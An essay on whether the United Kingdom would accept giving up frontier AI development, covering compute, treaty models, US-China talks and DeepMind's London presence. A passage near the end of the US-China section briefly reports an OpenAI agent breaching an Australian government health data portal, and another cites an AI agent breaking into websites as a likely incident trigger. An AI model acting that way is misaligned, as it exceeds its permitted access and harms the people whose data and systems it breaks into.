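# Would the United Kingdom give up building frontier AI? Its incentives to accept or refuse non-frontier status

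## What does it mean for a country to give up frontier AI?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, draft contracts, work on open mathematical problems and operate a computer on a user's behalf. A handful of companies, most of them American, build them. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would deliberately keep the number of builders small. Most states would give up making such models in return for access to them, a share of the gains, or influence over how the builders behave. The United Kingdom is an awkward candidate for such a bargain because it hosts important laboratories and its government runs a body that tests other developers' models, but no British-owned company builds at the frontier. Whether Britain would accept depends first on what it would be giving up, and "frontier AI" covers many separate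 things.

The frontier also moves, so a country that stops advancing falls behind it without ever deciding to. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). During that period, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which both companies cite, according to PYMNTS in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

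### Training, inference, weights and compute

Developers make a model by training it on enormous quantities of text and other data. Training runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. When a user asks a question, chips in a data centre use the weights to compute an answer, which is called inference. Both training and inference use compute, which engineers count in chips or in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic).

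GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gives a sense of the scale of frontier training. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the training run its largest so far and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) places the run at Abilene and puts its length at 90 to 120 days and its cost at $500 million to $1 billion. The cost is a rough estimate that multiplies GPUs by hours by an assumed rental price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, and it excludes salaries and failed experiments. Infobae names no source for the duration.

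Frontier AI also takes buildings and electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits, puts Abilene's computing hardware at about 824 megawatts in November 2026 (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI reckons that four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and it warns that one site can host many jobs at once. If Astra's chips sat in the Nvidia racks that Infobae uses for its projections, 100,000 of them would need a little under 200 megawatts, roughly a quarter of Abilene's figure. The next run could be much bigger, since by Epoch AI's figures the record for the largest AI data centre by computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

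None of the November flagships in TecAdmin's roundup is open-weight, so the public can't download their weights. Customers use the models over the internet, while the weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners. So a country can use frontier AI every day without having the weights.

### Incapacity, policy and promise

A state may lack frontier AI because it cannot build it, has decided not to, or has promised not to. All three count as non-frontier status and can look identical from outside, but their value in a negotiation differs greatly.

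Britain cannot currently build frontier AI. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the country as "not home to any major AI developers". In September 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Britain had no equivalent of its own. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that British testers would get the latest models. This incapacity weakens Britain's bargaining position, because other states have no reason to offer it anything for not building this year what it could not build anyway.

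Policy is different because the country could build frontier AI, or soon could, and the government chooses not to. The clearest British example comes from another technology. In 1971 ministers cancelled Black Arrow, a satellite launcher that British engineers had already built and flown. No minister has announced such a decision on AI, though government spending can be read as suggesting something similar. The first two contracts under the £180 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Programme, which the Cabinet Office announced on 2 December 2026 in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, went to Arondite, for running AI across military systems, and to Doubleword, for cheaper computing in government. Neither project is a frontier model. A partner might value a policy of abstention but could not rely on it for long, since the next government can reverse it. The option to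 reverse it also gives the abstaining state some leverage, because it can threaten to start building frontier AI.

A binding promise, or renunciation, removes the threat. Britain has made no such promise on AI, but it has made one on biological weapons, as a party to the 1972 convention that forbids members to develop or stockpile them. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it is one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, not one of the many that promised to abstain. The biological convention has no inspectorate, so other members largely have to take Britain's word. For other states to offer something in return for an AI promise, it would probably have to define the forbidden act, include some way to check compliance, and set a penalty for breaking it.

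Even a state that cannot build frontier AI can bargain with its freedom to try later, but giving up that freedom creates a new vulnerability. If an American supplier cut Britain off tomorrow, Britain could start catching up the same day, however slowly. If Britain had renounced frontier AI by treaty, it would first have to withdraw or establish that the other side had broken the treaty. The terms of exit therefore matter as much to Britain as the benefits.

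### What a promise could cover

Giving up frontier AI means promising not to develop it. "Develop" could cover at least six activities, and Britain's position differs from one to the next.

The narrowest promise would be not to train models above some compute threshold. Nothing public shows anyone in Britain training at the scale of Astra, but smaller training runs do happen, or soon will. In June 2026 Cosine, a London company, signed up BT, HSBC, BAE and others for a British model called Lumen Sovereign, to be trained on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI (Constantin, 2026, *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*). The model is for organisations with highly sensitive data and is backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme (Mobile News, *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*). *Sovereign AI for Central Government*, from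 the industry body techUK, describes it as "Britain's first sovereign frontier AI model". A treaty would need a much stricter definition of "frontier", and no published result yet shows Lumen performing close to Claude Fable 5.2.

Whether projects like Lumen survive would depend on how the parties set the threshold. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), which Matt Clifford wrote for the government, bases its projections on compute requirements growing fourfold a year. At that pace, a fixed limit set at today's frontier would be one sixty-fourth of the frontier after three years, and Britain would be barred from quite ordinary work. A limit that rose with the frontier would restrict Britain much less, letting it build in 2029 what only the leaders can build now and barring it only from catching up with them.

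Owning a developer is separate from training a model. Britain owns no frontier developer, since Google DeepMind, the obvious candidate, belongs to Google's American parent company, Alphabet. The state does hold stakes lower in the AI supply chain. In November 2026 its Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank joined a funding round of more than £500 million for Fractile, a chip designer in London and Bristol, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Fractile designs hardware that runs models, so a ban on owning developers need not cover it, but a ban on owning "AI companies" would cover it unintentionally.

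Britain hosts frontier laboratories. Clifford counted DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, which have "significant" offices there, as leading frontier companies in the capital. The Indian Express's statement that Britain is home to no major developer is defensible if "home" refers to ownership. Careless wording of the promise could do the most damage here, because a researcher in London can design or supervise a training run in Texas. If the promise covered only training on British soil, the London laboratories could carry on much as before. If it covered any contribution to frontier development, they might have to close or leave the country.

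Britain also has data centres, such as Isambard-AI, but it lacks very large ones. The top sites in Epoch AI's rankings, current and planned, are all in the United States, and the biggest planned one, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A promise to give up frontier AI might restrict such sites in Britain, because the same chips can be used for training or inference and an inspector would want to know which. Limiting data centres would hurt Britain more than limiting training, since hospitals, banks and ministries will need inference no matter who trains the models.

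Britain's main AI activity is running foreign models. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary when Clifford's plan appeared, called the country the third largest AI market in the world. According to a University of Cambridge policy brief, however, British partnerships with the big technology companies amount to access agreements that build little capacity at home, and the result may be "managed dependence". No sensible bargain would ask Britain to stop using foreign models, because access to them is what it would be offered for giving up frontier development. The argument would be over whether Britain could run the models on its own premises, using weights it holds itself, or only through a service that the supplier can switch off.

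Finally, a country could give up publishing model weights. Developers with British roots publish weights for models below the frontier. Stability AI, a London company, released those of its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and Google publishes those of its smaller Gemma models, which DeepMind helped to build. The Cambridge brief recommends going further and making Britain a hub for open-source AI. A state that wanted to limit the spread of powerful models would care a great deal about this, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. Britain would lose little by making this concession now, but it would lose more if the Cambridge advice became policy.

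### Today's Britain or a later one

Britain would give up almost nothing it has today by making a narrow promise not to train frontier models, because it has no such training to stop. But it could be giving up a lot that it might otherwise have later.

Suppose that having its own frontier developer would be worth *V* to Britain, and that its chance of getting one without the bargain is *p*. Promising not to build one then costs Britain about *p* × *V*, minus what it would have spent trying. If *V* were £100 billion, to take an invented figure, the promise would cost £2 billion at a 2% chance and £20 billion at a 20% chance, before that deduction. British negotiators would therefore have good reason to argue that *p* is high, and the other side to argue that it is low.

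Clifford recommended expanding the government's research computing at least twentyfold by 2030. But he also assumed that frontier computing would grow fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years, so a twentyfold expansion would leave the public machines about fifty times further behind the frontier than they started. He intended them for researchers and start-ups, and expected private money to supply most of the country's compute. The Cambridge brief also calls Britain's £2 billion of AI investment modest compared with what other nations have committed.

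Britain's position may not improve with time. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government, warned in October 2026 that without "deliberate and urgent action" Britain would fall behind and become a "high-value AI customer" (Cyprus Mail, *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty*, 2026). If the council is right, a bargain that locked in today's position might leave Britain better off than refusing it.

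Clifford's plan of January 2025 gave official ambition its slogan, that Britain should be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". In his opening summary, the phrase introduces the idea that Britain should be "the best state partner to those building frontier AI", with national champions at critical layers of the industry. Later he wrote that "we must be an AI maker, not just an AI taker", and explained that this required British companies at the frontier itself. If Britain gave up frontier training in a bargain but still designed chips and hosted laboratories, it could claim to meet the summary's version but could not meet the later one. The later version is the closest the plan comes to refusing such a bargain in advance.

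The department that published the plan no longer exists (Giacomelli, 2026, *After DSIT, Britain's next AI test is sovereignty*), and ministers' language has softened a little. "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas," Narayan said in the October 2026 announcement, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026). The word "entirely" allows for some reliance. The Council for Science and Technology similarly asked for continued access to the world's most advanced systems alongside some domestic capability, perhaps including a publicly governed British model. British documents disagree about how much capability "sovereignty" requires, but a government could satisfy both of these positions under a narrow renunciation, as long as the threshold left room for models like Lumen.

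## Who would ask Britain to renounce frontier AI, and what would they offer?

The detailed versions of this bargain come from lawyers, researchers and think tanks, and none is a government's offer to Britain. The two governments best placed to make one, the United States and China, show little interest in limiting AI. Donald Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In early December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, told a forum in Hong Kong that China should not restrain its industry unnecessarily, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported in *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Either government could still ask other countries to hold back while it pressed ahead, possibly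 in private.

Washington could also discourage foreign frontier projects without a formal agreement. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank on security policy, advised the US government to support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier compute. Countries satisfied with American products have less reason to build rivals. Britain would get access and remain free to build, but would have no guarantee that the access would last.

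### The nuclear bargain

Most proposals for a formal agreement borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states that had built and exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, so it qualified as a nuclear-weapon state, along with the United States, the Soviet Union, France and China.

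Under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons. Article III requires them to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts their civil nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for it. Article VI commits every member, including the five with weapons, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice under Article X if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

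Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the non-nuclear states' promises are much easier to check than those of the five nuclear states. Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but Article IV does not specify how much help with civilian nuclear technology is enough, Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament, and all five states still have arsenals. Non-nuclear members have complained about this for decades, yet almost all of them have stayed, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. One reason is that each member also benefits when its neighbours give up the bomb, even if the five never disarm.

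In an AI version of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV would become a promise of access to models and computing, and Article VI a promise that the builders would restrain themselves. Britain has been one of the nuclear treaty's privileged members for half a century, but in this one it would be among the countries giving up the technology. Its negotiators would know from experience how lightly the builders can take a promise like Article VI.

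### A club of allies

In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, proposed a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Members could build frontier AI as long as developers on their territory met common safety standards aimed at catastrophic risks. Governments would find those developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing. Members would also try to stop outsiders from building dangerous systems by denying them advanced chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models.

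A central organisation would issue the standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts and other members would check compliance, and the United States would pursue lapses through intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. A state that broke the rules could be expelled, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. The Biden administration made a start on such a club in January 2025, when its chip-export tiers put Britain among 18 favoured partners, but the Trump administration dropped the tiers that May.

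Britain would be inside O'Keefe's club and would not have to renounce anything. He lists it among the countries that hold key intellectual property or make key inputs for AI chips, and he credits it with starting the international discussion of frontier AI risks. O'Keefe would oblige the states that gain most from AI to fund benefits for others, especially members in the Global South, so Britain might have to pay. Those benefits could include subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved inference capacity, and cash. Britain is rich but owns no frontier developer, so it could plausibly argue that it should receive some of these benefits.

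O'Keefe also warns that sharing compute or weights with countries in return for abstaining could destabilise the agreement if a state took them, then left and kept them. The builders would therefore be most reluctant to give Britain the assured access that would make renunciation safe, with the weights on British machines.

Access may also be a weaker inducement than it sounds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, presents benefit-sharing as a way to attract states behind the frontier. It also cites a suggestion by Claire Dennis and others that sharing might appeal to the leading states because it could increase their global market share. Britain is already a large customer for American AI. If the builders offered it only what they were already trying to sell it, Britain would be giving up the option of building frontier AI in exchange for a normal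 commercial relationship.

The same review describes a plan by Robert Trager and others that relies more on pressure. An International AI Organisation would certify whole countries, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both joined, most other states would find it very hard to stay out. Britain would have to enforce the common standards to keep access to those markets, though certification does not in itself require a country to stop building frontier AI.

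Other proposals would bring together middle powers such as Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, without either superpower. Members might pool money to build a jointly owned frontier model, or use trade pressure to make the superpowers slow down. They have some leverage. O'Keefe points out that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that South Korea's Samsung is one of only two major competitors to Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips. But these companies depend on American customers and technology, so the United States could retaliate.

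A middle-power club would suit Britain in one respect, because Britain could promise not to build a frontier model alone and still own part of one. The members would enforce the rules through joint export controls. The main danger for Britain is that Washington might see the club as hostile and withdraw Britain's current privileged access.

### A ban for everyone

Under a universal cap, nobody may build past a set limit. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), drew on both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical treaty is the closer model because it applies the same prohibition to every member, with no exception for a privileged group.

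The fullest recent version comes from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that believes AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. Members could keep using existing AI judged safe. Separate arrangements could settle the details of inspection, as in the nuclear treaty.

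MIRI's team describes its thresholds as best guesses that need more study. Its training threshold is low by current standards, at roughly three times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 chips, each with a peak speed of around 10¹⁵ operations a second. At a third of that speed, the whole machine would reach the threshold in about a week. A cap at this level could therefore stop British projects that are well short of the frontier, perhaps including Lumen.

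Britain would still give up much less than the United States or China, which would have to halt the work in which they lead. The gap between Britain and the leaders would stop growing, and the builders' restraint would begin on the first day, whereas under Article VI it waits on future negotiations. Britain would mainly gain safety from other countries' AI. How much that is worth depends on how dangerous ministers think frontier AI is. If they think the danger is small, they would see the cap as a loss of the medical, scientific and economic gains from better models, and nobody could compensate Britain with access to those models.

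A cap would not end British dependence either, because American companies would still hold the weights of the best existing models. Britain would also worry about cheating, since a hidden training run is worth most when everyone else has stopped. It probably could not detect one in Texas or Inner Mongolia without help, so it would have to trust the United States and China to watch each other.

The idea has some support among American politicians. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, as VOA reported. She is in a small minority for now, and the president takes nearly the opposite position.

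### Two builders, with Britain outside

The United States and China could instead make an agreement that mainly concerns each other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the United States leading China by about seven months, and argues that the signatories' incentives may be sensitive to the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Britain is neither, so if the two governments designed a deal around that gap, they would have little reason to consult Britain.

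Superpowers might also restrain each other without signing anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Each state expects this, so none makes the attempt. The paper argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position. It also recommends nonproliferation, to keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors, and competitiveness, with states using AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

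Britain isn't a rogue actor, so the strategy gives nobody a particular reason to stop it building frontier AI. Nor does it give anyone a reason to compensate Britain for abstaining. The enforcers would be rival states acting on their own judgement, and they could still threaten sites in Britain with sabotage. If an American company ran part of a decisive project in a British data centre or from its London offices, a rival might treat those sites as targets.

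An American-Chinese agreement could also copy the NPT more directly. The two powers would go on building, everyone else would promise not to, and the builders would offer access and perhaps some eventual restraint in return. Britain would have the most to lose under this design, because it would promise to stay where it was while the leaders pulled further ahead. It would depend on the two builders to keep their word and would have no vote if they changed the terms. Under a universal cap the leaders would halt too, and in an allied club Britain could keep its right to build and would have a say in the rules.

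Britain might find it hard to refuse two powers that wanted to remain the only builders of frontier AI. American companies design most of the advanced chips it would need, and refusing could also put its access to models at risk. Its main bargaining strength would probably be the researchers in its laboratories. The two powers would want to keep them out of new projects elsewhere, and might offer Britain something for its help.

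### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The duopoly is the only one of these designs backed by talks between the relevant governments, though the talks have produced little so far. China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led it. The two governments then announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

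The incident channel is the most concrete result, but its rules are still unclear. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would have to make its companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree when to tell each other. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance.

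On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included this agreement, and neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Washington had meanwhile tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in data centres abroad.

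The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the US–China AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. No account of that meeting had surfaced by early December, so it is unclear whether it happened. Trump and Xi may discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami later in December. So far they have announced no limits on what either country may train, and no request that a third country give up frontier AI.

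Britain has no formal seat because the dialogue is bilateral and runs through a trade channel with one lead from each side. British testers might contribute indirectly through what they tell their American counterparts, but Washington and Beijing will need Britain less as a go-between if they begin to exchange testing methods directly. The incident channel also leaves out third countries. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals. If something similar happened to a British hospital, the channel would not oblige Washington or Beijing to tell London.

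## How much frontier AI does Britain already have?

Many of the researchers who might give Britain some bargaining strength work for American companies. The best-known group is at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models from offices in London and California. Britain gets jobs, tax revenue and expertise from having them in the country, but it doesn't own the models they work on and has no legal say over those models.

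### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 for an estimated $650 million, according to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) record that the founders resigned as directors of the British company on 24 January 2014 and that three new directors replaced them that day. Hassabis kept running the laboratory from London, and in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its Californian AI laboratory.

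In August 2026 Hassabis handed daily management of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Hassabis became the laboratory's chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, splitting the laboratory between two continents had complicated decisions, and Google's most powerful model was months late. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important AI coding project, also moved from Britain to California. Google calls London an important hub, and Hassabis still works there, but most of the people who direct Gemini now work in Mountain View.

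Google does not publish DeepMind's British headcount. The forecasting company FutureSearch points out that the accounts of the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, don't include one because other Alphabet companies employ the staff. The nearest figure comes from a union campaign. Fortune (2026) reported in May that recognition would cover around 1,000 staff tied to the London office. The number who work on Gemini is not public.

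Google also does not appear to have said where it trains Gemini or keeps the weights. The British company almost certainly does neither on its own machines. At the end of 2024 it had fixed assets of only £1.3 million and valued its computers at zero after depreciation, according to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy that year, an average of about 0.8 megawatts, or roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for the hardware at Abilene. In the first half of 2026 it paid its suppliers about £15 million, according to figures DeepMind (2026) filed with the government. Alphabet plans to spend up to $205 billion this year on data centres and other capital projects.

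The London researchers therefore probably run their experiments on computers that other Alphabet companies own, in Britain or elsewhere. Google may well keep copies of Gemini in British data centres to serve local customers. If so, British ministers would have no more right to use those copies than any other customer.

### What Britain gets from hosting it

Alphabet companies pay DeepMind Technologies Limited to do research for them under contract. In 2024 they paid £1,325 million, about 19% more than DeepMind's costs, and that margin produced most of its taxable profit. Google's earnings from Gemini don't enter the calculation, so however profitable Gemini became, DeepMind's British tax bill would rise only if Alphabet bought more research or paid a higher margin.

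The company's tax charge for 2024 was £57 million, about half of which was an accounting entry for past losses it had used up. For comparison, the London trading firm XTX Markets, which has fewer than 200 full-time staff, owed around £580 million in corporation tax for 2025, according to City AM's *Alex Gerko’s XTX paid more than £500m in corporation tax in 2025* (2026).

Tax on DeepMind's salaries is probably worth much more than its corporation tax. The company spent £1,012 million on staff and related costs in 2024, and Britain's top rate of income tax is 45%. If a third of that spending reached the Treasury as income tax and national insurance, it would come to about £340 million a year, six times the corporation tax charge. That share is a guess, because the staff total includes costs other than pay and the accounts don't break it down.

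Britain also gains skills, since people who leave DeepMind often stay in London. David Silver, who led its work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left earlier in 2026 to found the London start-up Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. The Straits Times reported that Simon Bouton, who oversaw DeepMind's operational staff, was planning to join another London start-up, CuspAI.

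Officials can also talk to DeepMind's senior people without flying to California. In December 2025 the government and DeepMind signed a memorandum on science, public services and closer work with AISI, which a minister described as non-binding in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). Such contact is useful, but how useful depends on who is in London and how much authority they have. After Hassabis's change of role, an opinion article, ThePrint's *London’s DeepMind loss leaves a very bitter taste* (2026), argued that governments should care where a company's top job is. That seems right here, because the executive who would decide whether to delay a dangerous version of Gemini now works in California.

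DeepMind has also lost some of the people whose job was to raise concerns. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to Google's own global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying. Some employees worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

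Some of DeepMind's British staff, concerned about military uses of AI, asked the company to recognise two unions. It refused in May 2026 but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Even if the unions win recognition, British law would guarantee them bargaining rights only over pay, hours and holidays, not a veto over a Pentagon contract or the release of a model.

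Google shows little sign of leaving. *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* (Alessi, 2026) announces a plan to buy 6 Pancras Square, one of Google's office buildings in King's Cross. The purchase makes it more likely that the jobs there will stay, but they could be in advertising sales rather than AI.

### What legal hold does the government have?

Google bought DeepMind eight years before Britain's present law on such purchases came into force. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 took effect in January 2022, as the law firm Akin notes, and ministers can use it to review deals only as far back as November 2020.

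Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers must get government approval before taking control of a company in any of 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI, computing hardware and defence. The duty applies when a buyer's share of the company or its votes would pass 25%, 50% or 75%, and a deal completed without approval is void. Ministers have 30 working days to decide whether to examine a purchase in detail. They can then approve it, attach conditions or block it, but only on grounds of national security.

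Ministers can also review deals that the parties don't have to report, including some sales and licences of technology. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

An American company that tried to buy Ineffable Intelligence would have to notify the UK government and wait for clearance. In March 2026 the government announced that it would drop companies using "off-the-shelf" AI from the notification rules and concentrate on those that develop or modify advanced AI, so Ineffable would almost certainly remain covered. The bid for Gooch & Housego, a British maker of specialist optics, is an example of the process. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* reports that Arlington Capital Partners, an American private-equity firm, offered £345.6 million for the company in July 2026, subject to national-security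 clearance.

Ministers could block the sale of Ineffable only if they showed that American ownership threatened British security. Lost jobs and profits would not be enough, and calling an ally's company a security risk could damage relations with Washington. A buyer could also hire the staff without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American start-up Inflection, including Suleyman, and paid to license its models. Ministers could call in a similar licence for review, but the Act gives them no power to stop researchers from changing jobs.

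The Act would do much less if Alphabet moved DeepMind's research to California. Alphabet already controls DeepMind, so giving its work to a team in Mountain View would not change who controls the company. Ministers might try to treat a transfer of patents or code as an acquisition of assets, but Alphabet companies pay for the research and probably own the results already. The government also intends to stop requiring notification of certain internal reorganisations, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), which may make even a formal transfer between Alphabet companies easier. Alphabet can also move jobs one at a time without a formal transfer, as it did with Kavukcuoglu's and Borgeaud's.

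The Act therefore gives Britain some power to prevent another sale like DeepMind's, but almost none to keep DeepMind in the country. To keep it, ministers have to make London a place where Alphabet wants to do research.

### Universities, American offices and British companies

Much of London's appeal to these companies comes from British universities. About 46,000 students graduated from AI-relevant courses in Britain in 2022, the most in Europe, compared with 32,000 in Germany, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Finland and some other countries produced more for their size.

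Nobody seems to know how many of these graduates stay in Britain. Clifford's plan described existing estimates of AI skills as imprecise and outdated, and the latest government-funded survey of the AI labour market at the time was from 2020. Kavukcuoglu went to California and Silver stayed in London, but people whose moves make the news are a poor guide to what 46,000 graduates do.

American laboratories hire some of the best researchers in London. OpenAI's British company employed an average of 110 people in 2025, twice as many as the year before, at a cost of £258 million, or about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) breaks the total down into £87.4 million in wages, £167.8 million in share awards and a little for pensions and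 other benefits. A few highly paid researchers probably raise the average. The American parent covers the British company's costs and adds a margin, much as Alphabet does for DeepMind. The British company's tax for 2025 was £11.4 million.

These offices keep researchers in Britain who might otherwise emigrate, but they also make those researchers expensive for anyone else to hire. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI programme and the further £140 million announced in the October Budget would together cover OpenAI's British staff costs for about two and a half years. A British project could offer staff a cause, and perhaps shares that might become valuable, but it would struggle to match the salaries.

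Arm, in Cambridge, is Britain's most important chip company. It designs the basic architecture of the processors in nearly all smartphones and in a growing number of data centres, then licenses it to other companies. SoftBank, a Japanese group, bought Arm in 2016 and still held about 90% of it after listing the shares in New York in 2023. Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm from SoftBank collapsed in 2022 after British, American and European regulators objected. Arm is a strength for Britain, but a Japanese company controls it, and its designs don't replace the Nvidia chips that most developers use for training.

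Fractile, the chip designer, is younger and still developing its product. Its November 2026 funding round valued it at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office. The state's share is probably tiny. The Sovereign AI fund doesn't disclose individual amounts, but it typically invests between £1 million and £10 million, and a £10 million stake would be about 0.2% of Fractile. The British Business Bank also invested. The other investors include CapitalG (Alphabet's growth fund) and two American venture capital firms.

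Two other London companies raised large sums in 2025. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind and belongs to Alphabet, raised $600 million. Nscale, which builds and runs AI data centres, raised $1.1 billion. Neither develops general-purpose models, so a promise about frontier AI would affect them only if it also restricted computing capacity.

Ineffable is the most likely of these companies to build something a treaty would count as frontier AI. Its $1.1 billion is slightly more than the top of Infobae's estimate for the GPT-6 Astra training run, so it could in principle pay for one run of that size, but it would have almost nothing left for salaries. Silver is known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and his company may need a different mix of computing from a chatbot developer. Ineffable is still much closer to the frontier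 in money and talent than Cosine, the company behind Lumen.

### Would DeepMind's London staff have to stop?

The answer would depend on whom Britain's promise bound and whether it covered helping others.

A narrow promise would bind the British state and British-owned companies, and forbid large training runs on British soil. DeepMind is American-owned and its runs probably happen abroad, so its staff could keep improving Gemini. The London offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could also carry on. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent, since Article II does not forbid non-nuclear states from helping one of the five nuclear states.

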